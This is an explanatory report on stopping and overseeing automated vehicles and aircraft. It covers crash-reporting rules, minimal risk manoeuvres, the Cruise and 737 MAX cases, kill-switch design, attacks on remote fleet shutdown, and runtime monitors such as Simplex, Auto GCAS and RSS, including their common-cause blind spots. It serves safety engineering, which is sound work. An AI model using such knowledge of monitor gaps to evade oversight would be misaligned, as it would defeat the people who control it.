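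Companies must report Level 2 crashes only if they are serious, for example if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The threshold is lower for crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS), and companies must report even those with only property damage. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, giving companies five days to report the more serious crashes instead of the one day originally allowed for a first report. In 2026, after a consultation that drew fourteen comments, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. It said the changes reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

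A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 crashes that meet the reporting criteria. One gets data from its cars automatically and reports 95, while the other depends on customer complaints and reports 20. The totals would make the second company's cars look safer. Tesla has reported far more Level 2 crashes than other manufacturers, probably in part because its cars send back a lot of data.

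The order also does not require companies to report how far their cars drove with the system on, so the figures do not give a crash rate. NHTSA warns that the reports may contain duplicates and unverified information, and companies can ask it to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted many of its reports months after the crashes, a delay Tesla attributed to a fault in its data collection. Other reports have been incomplete, including Cruise's first ones on the pedestrian its robotaxi dragged in San Francisco.

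The UN rules cover more than crashes. According to Sidley, manufacturers must monitor their automated vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to update the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. If the manufacturer argued that its cars would rarely need to stop on a motorway, but reports show that they stop there every week, the authority has grounds to reopen the approval.

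According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. But some thresholds depend on the triggers for the event data recorder (EDR), and these triggers work poorly for some vehicles. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), the manufacturers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA warned that three triggers for lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. The trigger for sudden deceleration, for example, is too sensitive for storing detailed data over several months. Hard braking in ordinary traffic could fill a lorry's recorder with harmless events, while a gentle impact with a cyclist might go unrecorded.

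Near misses could reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, but they are hard to define. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October paper that GlobalAutoRegs lists. The best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

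This would still produce far too many false alarms to be used for reporting individual near misses. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of dangerous stretches of driving and wrongly flags 20% of normal ones. In a million normal stretches and ten dangerous ones, it would flag eight real events and 200,000 false ones. The measure is more useful for comparing a fleet with its own past, since a sudden rise in alarms after a software update would be worth investigating even if most of them were false.

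In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. One proposed chapter may give manufacturers more advice on data monitoring, capture, reporting and governance. NHTSA will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027.

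## Stopping a vehicle or aircraft safely

The emergency stop button on a factory machine is the usual model for an AI "kill switch". IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories, and Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* defines them the same way.

| Category | What the stop does | Example |
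|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | A saw loses power and its blade runs down |
| 1 | Uses power to bring the machine to a halt, then cuts it | A robot arm brakes along its path, then loses power |
| 2 | Uses power to bring the machine to a halt and leaves it on | A conveyor pauses and holds its position |

An emergency stop must use category 0 or 1 and override every other function, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. Category 2 leaves power on, so a fault could set the machine moving again. The trade magazine Control Design adds that a machine needs a reset after a category 0 stop. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure", so even in a factory the builder must first reduce the danger in other ways, such as fitting guards.

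Cutting power to a car's motor leaves the car coasting. From 130 km/h on a level road, a typical car in neutral rolls for more than two kilometres. If the steering also stopped responding, the car would leave its lane on the first bend. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that continues straight crosses the lane marking after about 43 metres, or 1.2 seconds at 130 km/h.

An automated car therefore needs something closer to category 1, with power available until it has stopped. Unlike a machine bolted to the floor, it must also find a suitable place to stop and steer there through moving traffic.

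### How an automated car stops itself

The minimal risk condition (MRC) is the stable, stopped state that a car seeks when it cannot continue. Engineers call the way it gets there a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the manoeuvre should stop the car in the safest achievable way, which may not be the quickest. Suppose a Level 4 car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway when one of its two main computers fails:

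1. The other computer detects the fault because regular messages from the first one have stopped.
2. The ADS checks whether it can still drive. If it can, it carries on. In a Level 3 car, a takeover request would normally come before any automatic stop.
3. The ADS chooses a stopping place that it can reach with the equipment still working.
4. It brakes and steers towards that place while continuing to avoid collisions.
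5. It tells the passengers what it is doing and warns other drivers, usually with hazard lights.
6. It applies the parking brake and stays put until its own checks or an operator confirm that it can move.

The ISO standard does not cover fault detection because the industry has no agreed way to classify the many possible causes. Detection is also the step most likely to fail, because there is no fault to detect when a car misclassifies a trailer as sky.

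A car that stops too readily is also a hazard. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking therefore allow a car to continue after a brief location error that only made it appear to have left its permitted area, but it must go straight to the minimal risk condition (MRC) if it recognises damage or misuse.

Proposed UN guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs gives several examples of where a car might stop, including its own lane, the shoulder, or a parking place beyond the next exit. The table compares three of them for a car two lanes from the shoulder. It assumes five seconds for each lane change and a speed of 80 km/h on the way to the exit.

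| Stopping place | Time to reach it | Distance | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In lane | 9 seconds | 163 metres | Traffic approaches from behind at full speed |
| Shoulder | 19 seconds | 524 metres | The car must see and cross two lanes |
| Exit 2 km ahead | About 90 seconds | 2 km | A second fault may occur on the way |

The European Commission requires fully automated vehicles to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared when stopping in lane, unless a severe failure justifies harder braking. This is half the rate of an emergency stop and gives following traffic more time to react. At this rate, a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) takes 36.1 / 4 = 9 seconds and 36.1² / (2 × 4) = 163 metres to stop.

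Suppose another car is following 50 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. That driver needs 163 metres to stop and keeps a safe gap. If the car in front had braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 82 metres and the driver behind would have hit it.

Manufacturers and regulators may disagree about whether a stop was good enough. Stanford CIS (2022) distinguishes the attainable minimal risk condition (MRC), which is the best a damaged automated driving system (ADS) can reach, from the expected MRC, which is the best the vehicle and road would allow if the ADS were working properly. If an ADS loses its right-hand sensors and stops in the fast lane beside an empty shoulder, it has reached the attainable MRC but not the expected one. SAE's J3016 currently defines MRC in the attainable sense,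 so a badly designed system can meet the definition even when it stops poorly.

This gap also affects reporting. In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft UN rules require a report when a car fails to reach the stopped condition, but not when it stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic while stopping (paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs). A regulator could receive no reports about a fleet that regularly stops in the fast lane.

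### What must still work

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, recommends a "Minimum Equipment List" for each mode of an automated vehicle, naming the subsystems that must be free of faults. Airlines use such lists to decide whether an aircraft may depart with a broken part. For a stop from motorway speed, a car needs at least:

- **Brakes:** a second way to apply them if the main unit fails, and a parking brake to hold the car on a slope.
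- **Steering:** a backup motor, since the car has only about a second to respond on the bend described above.
- **Power:** a separate supply. If the equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts for 19 seconds, it uses about 8 watt-hours, far less than a laptop battery holds, so the difficulty lies in keeping the wiring separate.
- **Perception:** enough working sensors to follow the lane and detect obstacles.
- **Computing:** a processor that can run the manoeuvre when the main one has failed.

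The car can keep a stopping path ready in the backup computer in case it loses all its sensors. But a path that was clear when the sensors failed may have another car in it nine seconds later. If the whole automated driving system (ADS) fails, it cannot carry out the manoeuvre. ISO treats a stop in that case as a separate vehicle function, called a failure mitigation strategy, which brings the car to a controlled halt without the ADS.

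### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard and steered slightly to the right, but hit her at about 30 km/h (Smart Cities Dive) and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

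The Cruise robotaxi pulled over because its software had classified the impact as a side collision. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor sideswipe, but Cruise acknowledged in the recall documents that NHTSA published that the car should have stayed still after its frontal collision with a pedestrian.

Other errors made this worse. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had also misjudged its location and had not registered that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

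Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise could have avoided dragging the pedestrian by having the car wait for remote confirmation before it moved again. A remote assistant with access to the side camera might well have seen the pedestrian's legs. Waiting can be dangerous if the car is on fire or on a railway crossing, but after a collision with a pedestrian it is nearly always better than moving.

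European rules would not necessarily have prevented Cruise's car from dragging the woman. They require a check before a vehicle resumes normal operation after an accident, but they also require the vehicle to aim for a minimal risk manoeuvre first. Cruise's car dragged her while it was still carrying out its fallback, so a check afterwards would have come too late.

Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), its remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play a video of the whole event. Transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the car pull over, and Cruise's staff did not mention it (ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath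 of October 2023 collision*).

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that this omission was part of the reason. Two days later the company paused its driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise's chief executive resigned the same month.

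The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Writing for Stanford CIS, Bryant Walker Smith noted that GM was also a client of the firm, and that the firm's report did not cover GM's internal discussions.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for filing incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December.

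### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Cruise car carried out the wrong manoeuvre with no human input. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, stopping the automation depended on the pilots. That automation, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed fixed rules written by engineers and was not AI.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Faulty readings triggered it on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

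Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within about four seconds, pull the nose back up and, if necessary, use two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it could move it about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in just over nine. A congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic.

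The NTSB found that Boeing had tested the assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. The real crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and height readings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but neither pilot used the switches. The day before, a different crew had experienced the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely.

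On the previous version of the 737, one switch disconnected automatic commands to the stabiliser and another disconnected the pilots' electric controls. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so pilots who used the switches to stop MCAS also lost electric control of the stabiliser and had to move it by turning a wheel by hand.

The Ethiopian crew used the switches but could not turn the wheel, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed hard on the tail. They apparently switched the electric motor back on to get their own controls working. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

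The FAA approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. It now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator. Most of these changes make the switches less necessary, which is sounder than expecting pilots to use them faster.

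### Landing or ending a flight

Some small aircraft have an automatic equivalent of the minimal risk manoeuvre. Garmin Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can take over if the pilot becomes incapacitated, or a passenger can start it by pressing a button. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, announces its plans by radio, lands and stops the engine. Its first complete use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure. The pilots were conscious but left it in control.

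A rocket that has gone off course cannot land safely, so operators destroy it before it can reach a populated area. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracks the rocket and sends a coded radio command that either stops the engines or sets off explosives that split the fuel tanks. The rocket breaks up over an area already cleared of people.

Newer rockets carry an autonomous flight safety system. Its computer calculates the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and compares it with limits that engineers loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the computer fires the explosives itself. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The system needs no radio link to make this decision, but nobody can correct a mistake in the limits during the flight. Because the system follows fixed rules, engineers can test them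 one by one.

On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, the rocket lost several engines and began to tumble. The autonomous system fired its explosives, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. At 500 metres per second, a rocket would travel 20 kilometres in that time. The computer had correctly triggered the explosives, but they were too weak to break up the tanks quickly. SpaceX had to strengthen the system and requalify it before the next flight.

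Drone operators have gentler options, but each has a trade-off. Suppose a 10-kilogram drone is flying at 20 metres per second, 120 metres above the ground, in a wind of 8 metres per second. The table compares cutting the motors with cutting them and opening a parachute that lowers the drone at 5 metres per second. It ignores air resistance on the falling drone and the time the parachute takes to open.

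| | Motors off | Motors off, parachute open |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the ground | 5 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Distance travelled | 99 metres | 192 metres |
| Energy at impact | 13,800 joules | 445 joules |

The parachute reduces the impact energy by a factor of about 31, but the drone lands almost twice as far away. The operator would want the parachute over a crowd, but beside an airport it might carry the drone into an aircraft's path.

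### Designing a shutdown mechanism

A shutdown mechanism needs a power supply and a signal path that do not depend on the AI. If a stop command has to pass through the AI's computer, it can fail when that computer freezes. The European Union requires class C6 drones, which fly set routes beyond the pilot's sight, to give the pilot a way to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system.

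The shutdown mechanism should also leave people with the controls they will need next. On the 737 MAX, the switches that stopped MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim controls. A separate switch for MCAS would have left those controls working.

A stop mechanism that is easy to activate is also easy to activate by mistake, so designers have to balance the risk of failing to stop against the risk of stopping unnecessarily. Suppose a stop signal travels through several channels, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed and the same chance of sending a false signal during a journey. If the channels fail independently, the likelihood of each kind of failure depends on how many channels must agree to trigger a stop.

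| Signals needed to stop | Chance of failing to stop | Chance of a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million |
| Either of two | 1 in a million | About 2,000 in a million |
| Both of two | About 2,000 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Any two of three | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |

A factory can accept an occasional false stop, so it may prefer a system in which either of two channels can trigger a shutdown. For a mechanism that destroys a rocket or halts a car on a motorway, a false activation and a failure to activate are both dangerous, so requiring two of three channels to agree is attractive. The benefit disappears if all three channels share a battery or a software fault.

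A cover or a second confirming action can prevent accidental use of a switch. But a passenger's stop button has to be easy to find, so designers need to limit its effect instead. European rules require fully automated vehicles to give passengers a way to request a stop. The request starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and does not cut the power, even if a child presses the button on a motorway at 130 km/h.

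A shutdown mechanism may sit unused for years, and a fault in it can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Regular tests limit that risk. For rare faults that only a test reveals,

chance of failure when needed ≈ failure rate × time between tests / 2

If a mechanism fails on average once in 100,000 hours and engineers test it every 1,000 hours, it has a 0.5% chance of being broken when needed. Testing it every ten hours reduces the chance to 0.005%. The tests must check the physical result as well as the signal, as the Starship flight showed. A car can briefly apply its backup brakes before each trip. Setting off a rocket's explosives would destroy the rocket, so engineers have to test samples and copies of the structure instead.

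The designer must also specify whether the brakes hold after the stop, which equipment keeps its power, who has control and what conditions allow a restart. Emergency crews need to know how to keep the vehicle still and how to move it. A car that has hit someone should be designed to stay still until a person has checked underneath it.

### Shutting down a whole fleet

When every vehicle runs the same software, a dangerous fault can affect them all at once. A company that can stop its fleet remotely does not have to wait for each owner or passenger to act. Cruise used this ability when it paused its driverless operations, and Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco power cut.

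A remote shutdown function would also be valuable to an attacker. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used a mobile connection to disable the transmission of a Jeep on an American motorway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Miller and Valasek had to find a flaw in the Jeep, but an attacker who stole the credentials for a fleet shutdown could use the manufacturer's own function.

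Digital signatures let each vehicle verify that a stop order came from the company. Requiring two employees to approve the order protects against a single stolen password or disgruntled insider. The order should start each car's own fallback manoeuvre, so that even a false order leads to controlled stops, although thousands of these can still block a city's ambulances.

Limiting how many cars an order can stop each minute would reduce the damage an attacker could do, but it would also slow a genuine shutdown. If a company with 3,000 cars can stop only 50 a minute, an attacker who goes unnoticed for ten minutes stops 500 of them, and a genuine shutdown of the whole fleet takes an hour. At an average of 20 km/h, the cars not yet stopped would drive a total of about 30,000 kilometres with a known fault. For less urgent faults, the company can tell cars to finish their trips and accept no new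 passengers, which keeps them from stopping in traffic.

The company must also decide what a car does when it loses contact. If it stops, anyone with a radio jammer can halt every car nearby. If it drives on, an attacker can prevent a shutdown by blocking the connection. A car could instead continue for a limited time, say ten minutes, and then park. Brief jamming would not stop it, and blocking a shutdown order would delay the stop by only about ten minutes.

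## Independent monitors that override the AI

A shutdown mechanism helps only if someone or something triggers it in time. A runtime monitor can trigger it without waiting for a person. It checks the vehicle many times a second and switches to a simpler controller when the vehicle nears a safety limit.

### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime monitors follow a design from the 1990s known as Simplex. It has three parts:

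- a complex controller, such as a neural network, that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that engineers have verified
- a monitor that selects which of the two controls the vehicle

Researchers first used Simplex to test new control software on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning and notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

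The design also eases the retraining problem. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that if the monitor treats the AI as a sealed box, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they change the network. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the AI itself.

### The switching rule

The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the vehicle is still inside the safe set, the states from which that controller can keep the vehicle from breaking a safety rule indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish these states from those that only break no rule now. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is going to.

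For a car approaching an obstacle, with full braking as the backup, the rule is to switch if

distance left ≤ distance covered before the next check + stopping distance after it

Suppose the monitor in the trailer example checks every tenth of a second and assumes the AI might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks. The car would cover 2.8 metres before the next check and then need 49.3 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore leave the AI in control until the trailer is about 52 metres away, and then it brakes. A real design would add a margin for errors in the measured distance and for delays in the brakes.

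An aircraft cannot stop, so its backup might be to circle at a safe height until someone works out what to do next. The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it did this as soon as the danger passed, the AI might return to the limit immediately, and control could switch back and forth several times a second. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition.

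In the original design, engineers prove in advance that the backup is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks during operation. The backup proposes a sequence of commands, and the monitor lets the AI act only after confirming a safe sequence to fall back on. This lets designers use a neural network even as the backup. In simulations of groups of F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

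### The aircraft standard

The standards body ASTM published F3269, a drone standard based on this idea, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), says it may also suit aspects of crewed aircraft. It covers any "complex function" that lacks the usual development evidence, including machine learning and parts bought from the car industry.

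ASTM adds a fourth part, an input manager, which checks data before the monitor and the backup use them. It might reject a compass heading of 400 degrees or a position that jumps two kilometres in a second.

The standard also distinguishes the outer limit, which marks where the system has failed, from the inner limit, where the monitor switches. Suppose a drone must stay within 500 metres of its operator. It flies at 20 metres per second, needs one second to detect the problem and switch, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It would travel 20 metres before braking and 50 while braking, so the inner limit can be at most 430 metres from the operator.

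Designers must then work out where the protection applies:

covered conditions = conditions where a monitor works ∩ conditions where a recovery works

If a drone's monitor works at any height but its only recovery method is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open, the drone is not protected below 30 metres. The designer has to add another recovery method for low flight or keep the AI from controlling the drone there.

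Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and backup need the same assurance level as the function they protect. The applicant therefore moves the most demanding assurance work from the AI to simpler components. ASTM warns designers not to use the method to compensate for a badly designed AI.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The best evidence that such a monitor can save lives comes from a system that oversees human pilots. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters in 2014. It contains no AI, and the pilot plays the part of the unverified controller. It works as follows:

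1. The system combines the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path clears the terrain, the pilot keeps control. If not, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

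Because the system predicts the recovery instead of the current path, it can intervene very late. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second loses 177 metres of height each second. If the roll takes one second and the pull-up loses another 450 metres, the recovery must start at least 627 metres above flat ground. These figures ignore the time it takes to build up to 5g.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was unconscious and could not supervise the aircraft, and a warning alone would have failed as the radio calls did.

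Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company gave the same figure when it announced the contract. This is the manufacturer's own count, and it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. But an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the system. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these.

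The US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan aims to equip all its F-16Vs with the system by the end of 2028, Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reported. Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for it after a jet disappeared in January, although the air force said a computer failure could have caused that crash.

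### Avoiding needless recoveries

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain why this order mattered by citing a pilot who told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection.

To define "too early", the developers had pilots in a 1995 study dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they classed a recovery as a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot might still have been about to pull up. In the 45-degree dive above, the system should therefore not act until the aircraft is below about 890 metres.

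The system stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a component it relies on has failed. A faulty attitude sensor could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for very low flying.

The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes more than 1,600 automatic recoveries during 141 hours of test flights. In the last test, the pilot flew low enough for an engineer on board to see dirt rising from the desert, and the system did not activate.

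This performance is hard to transfer to other aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluated a NASA version tuned for light aeroplanes. The system protected well, but it activated unnecessarily on more than 30% of flights, especially near airports, where light aeroplanes deliberately spend a lot of time close to the ground as they come in to land.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

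The US Air Force has also let neural networks fly a fighter. The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that can run experimental flight software. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to the Air Force, the team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

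The networks flew with several layers of protection. The Air Current describes "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently. They did not need to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

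If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot could hardly notice and correct an error in that time, so the automatic limits and the agreed minimum distance probably mattered more than the pilots in the final moments. The pilots would be more useful against slower problems, such as an AI drifting towards the edge of the test area.

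The flights are weak evidence about how often the AI would need stopping. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, so the flights tested different versions of the system. Even if one version had flown all 21 without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. DARPA's programme manager told ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, that the first AI flights had differed somewhat from simulations. When Lockheed Martin tested missile-evasion AI on the aircraft in 2026, the aircraft still carried pilots who could disengage the AI, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

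### Neural networks for collision avoidance

ACAS X is a newer family of collision-avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS. Its designers computed the best advice for a vast number of encounters in advance and stored it in tables. These can take up several gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce them.

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, used 45 neural networks. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, according to *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022). Together they have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

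These networks are small enough for formal verification, which mathematically checks every input in a range instead of testing samples. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, within specified ranges of distance and speed.

Proofs of this kind cover one piece of advice at a time, but in a real encounter each piece of advice moves the aircraft and changes the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found that the networks could allow a collision even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight. Other researchers have proved that HCAS and VCAS, open-source networks of the same kind, avoid collisions over whole encounters. Such analysis can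 therefore support a safety claim, but only for the network analysed.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a hybrid, known as Safety Nets, that combines the networks with the original table. The hybrid divides the possible encounters into boxes. Before flight, a verification tool checks whether all the advice the network could give in each box agrees with the table. In flight, the system uses the network in the boxes that passed and the table in the rest, so it always agrees with the table but stores only part of it.

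This works because the table supplies a correct answer for every encounter. Nobody has a table of correct answers for camera images of roads.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In cars, the best-known rule for a monitor is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For two cars in one lane, the rear car must keep far enough back to stop even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. The minimum distance is

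d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_r is the least it will brake afterwards
- b_f is the hardest the front car could brake

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

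Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and braking of 6 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The minimum distance is

13.9 + 0.4 + 71.4 − 48.2 = 37.5 metres

Above this distance, RSS does not restrict the planning software. Below it, the car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at 6 m/s² or more once the response time is over. For a stationary trailer the last term is zero, so the car would have to start responding 86 metres away. That is comfortably within the 120 metres available, provided the system has detected the trailer.

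RSS guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident, so a car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind. But *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that the monitor does not have to infer the other driver's intentions, because the formula assumes the worst the front car can do.

The guarantee also depends on the numbers the manufacturer puts in. If a wet road limits the rear car to braking at 4 metres per second squared, the minimum distance rises to 73 metres, and a car that kept 37.5 metres could crash despite obeying its own rule. If the manufacturer always assumed the wet figure, other drivers would keep pulling into the 73-metre gap and triggering the response again. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) acknowledges that these responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel use.

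### When one cause disables both

Suppose an AI makes one dangerous error per 10,000 hours, and its monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous error gets through once in ten million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The two may not be independent, though. Low sun can blind the camera that both of them use, or a failed power supply can stop both computers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If it affects a share s of the AI's errors, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest, then

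uncaught errors per hour = AI errors per hour × (s + (1 − s) × m)

When s is 2%, the rate rises about twentyfold, to roughly 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The table lists uncaught errors per billion hours.

| AI errors that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 110 |
| 2% | 2,100 | 2,010 |

In the bottom row, making the monitor ten times better prevents hardly any more errors, so the manufacturer would do better to give the monitor its own sensor. For a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, the rates in the middle column amount to 30 uncaught errors a year in the top row and about 630 in the bottom row.

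Proving that the monitor rarely fails at the same time as the AI is hard. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor fails in less than 2% of AI errors, the manufacturer would need to observe about 150 errors, with the monitor working in every one. At one error per 10,000 hours, collecting them on the road would take about 1.5 million hours. Simulation can produce errors faster, but it may leave out the glare or dirt that would blind both systems.

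Even if separate teams write the two programs, both can fail on the same inputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Neural networks trained on similar images could have the same problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor rather than copies of the same component.

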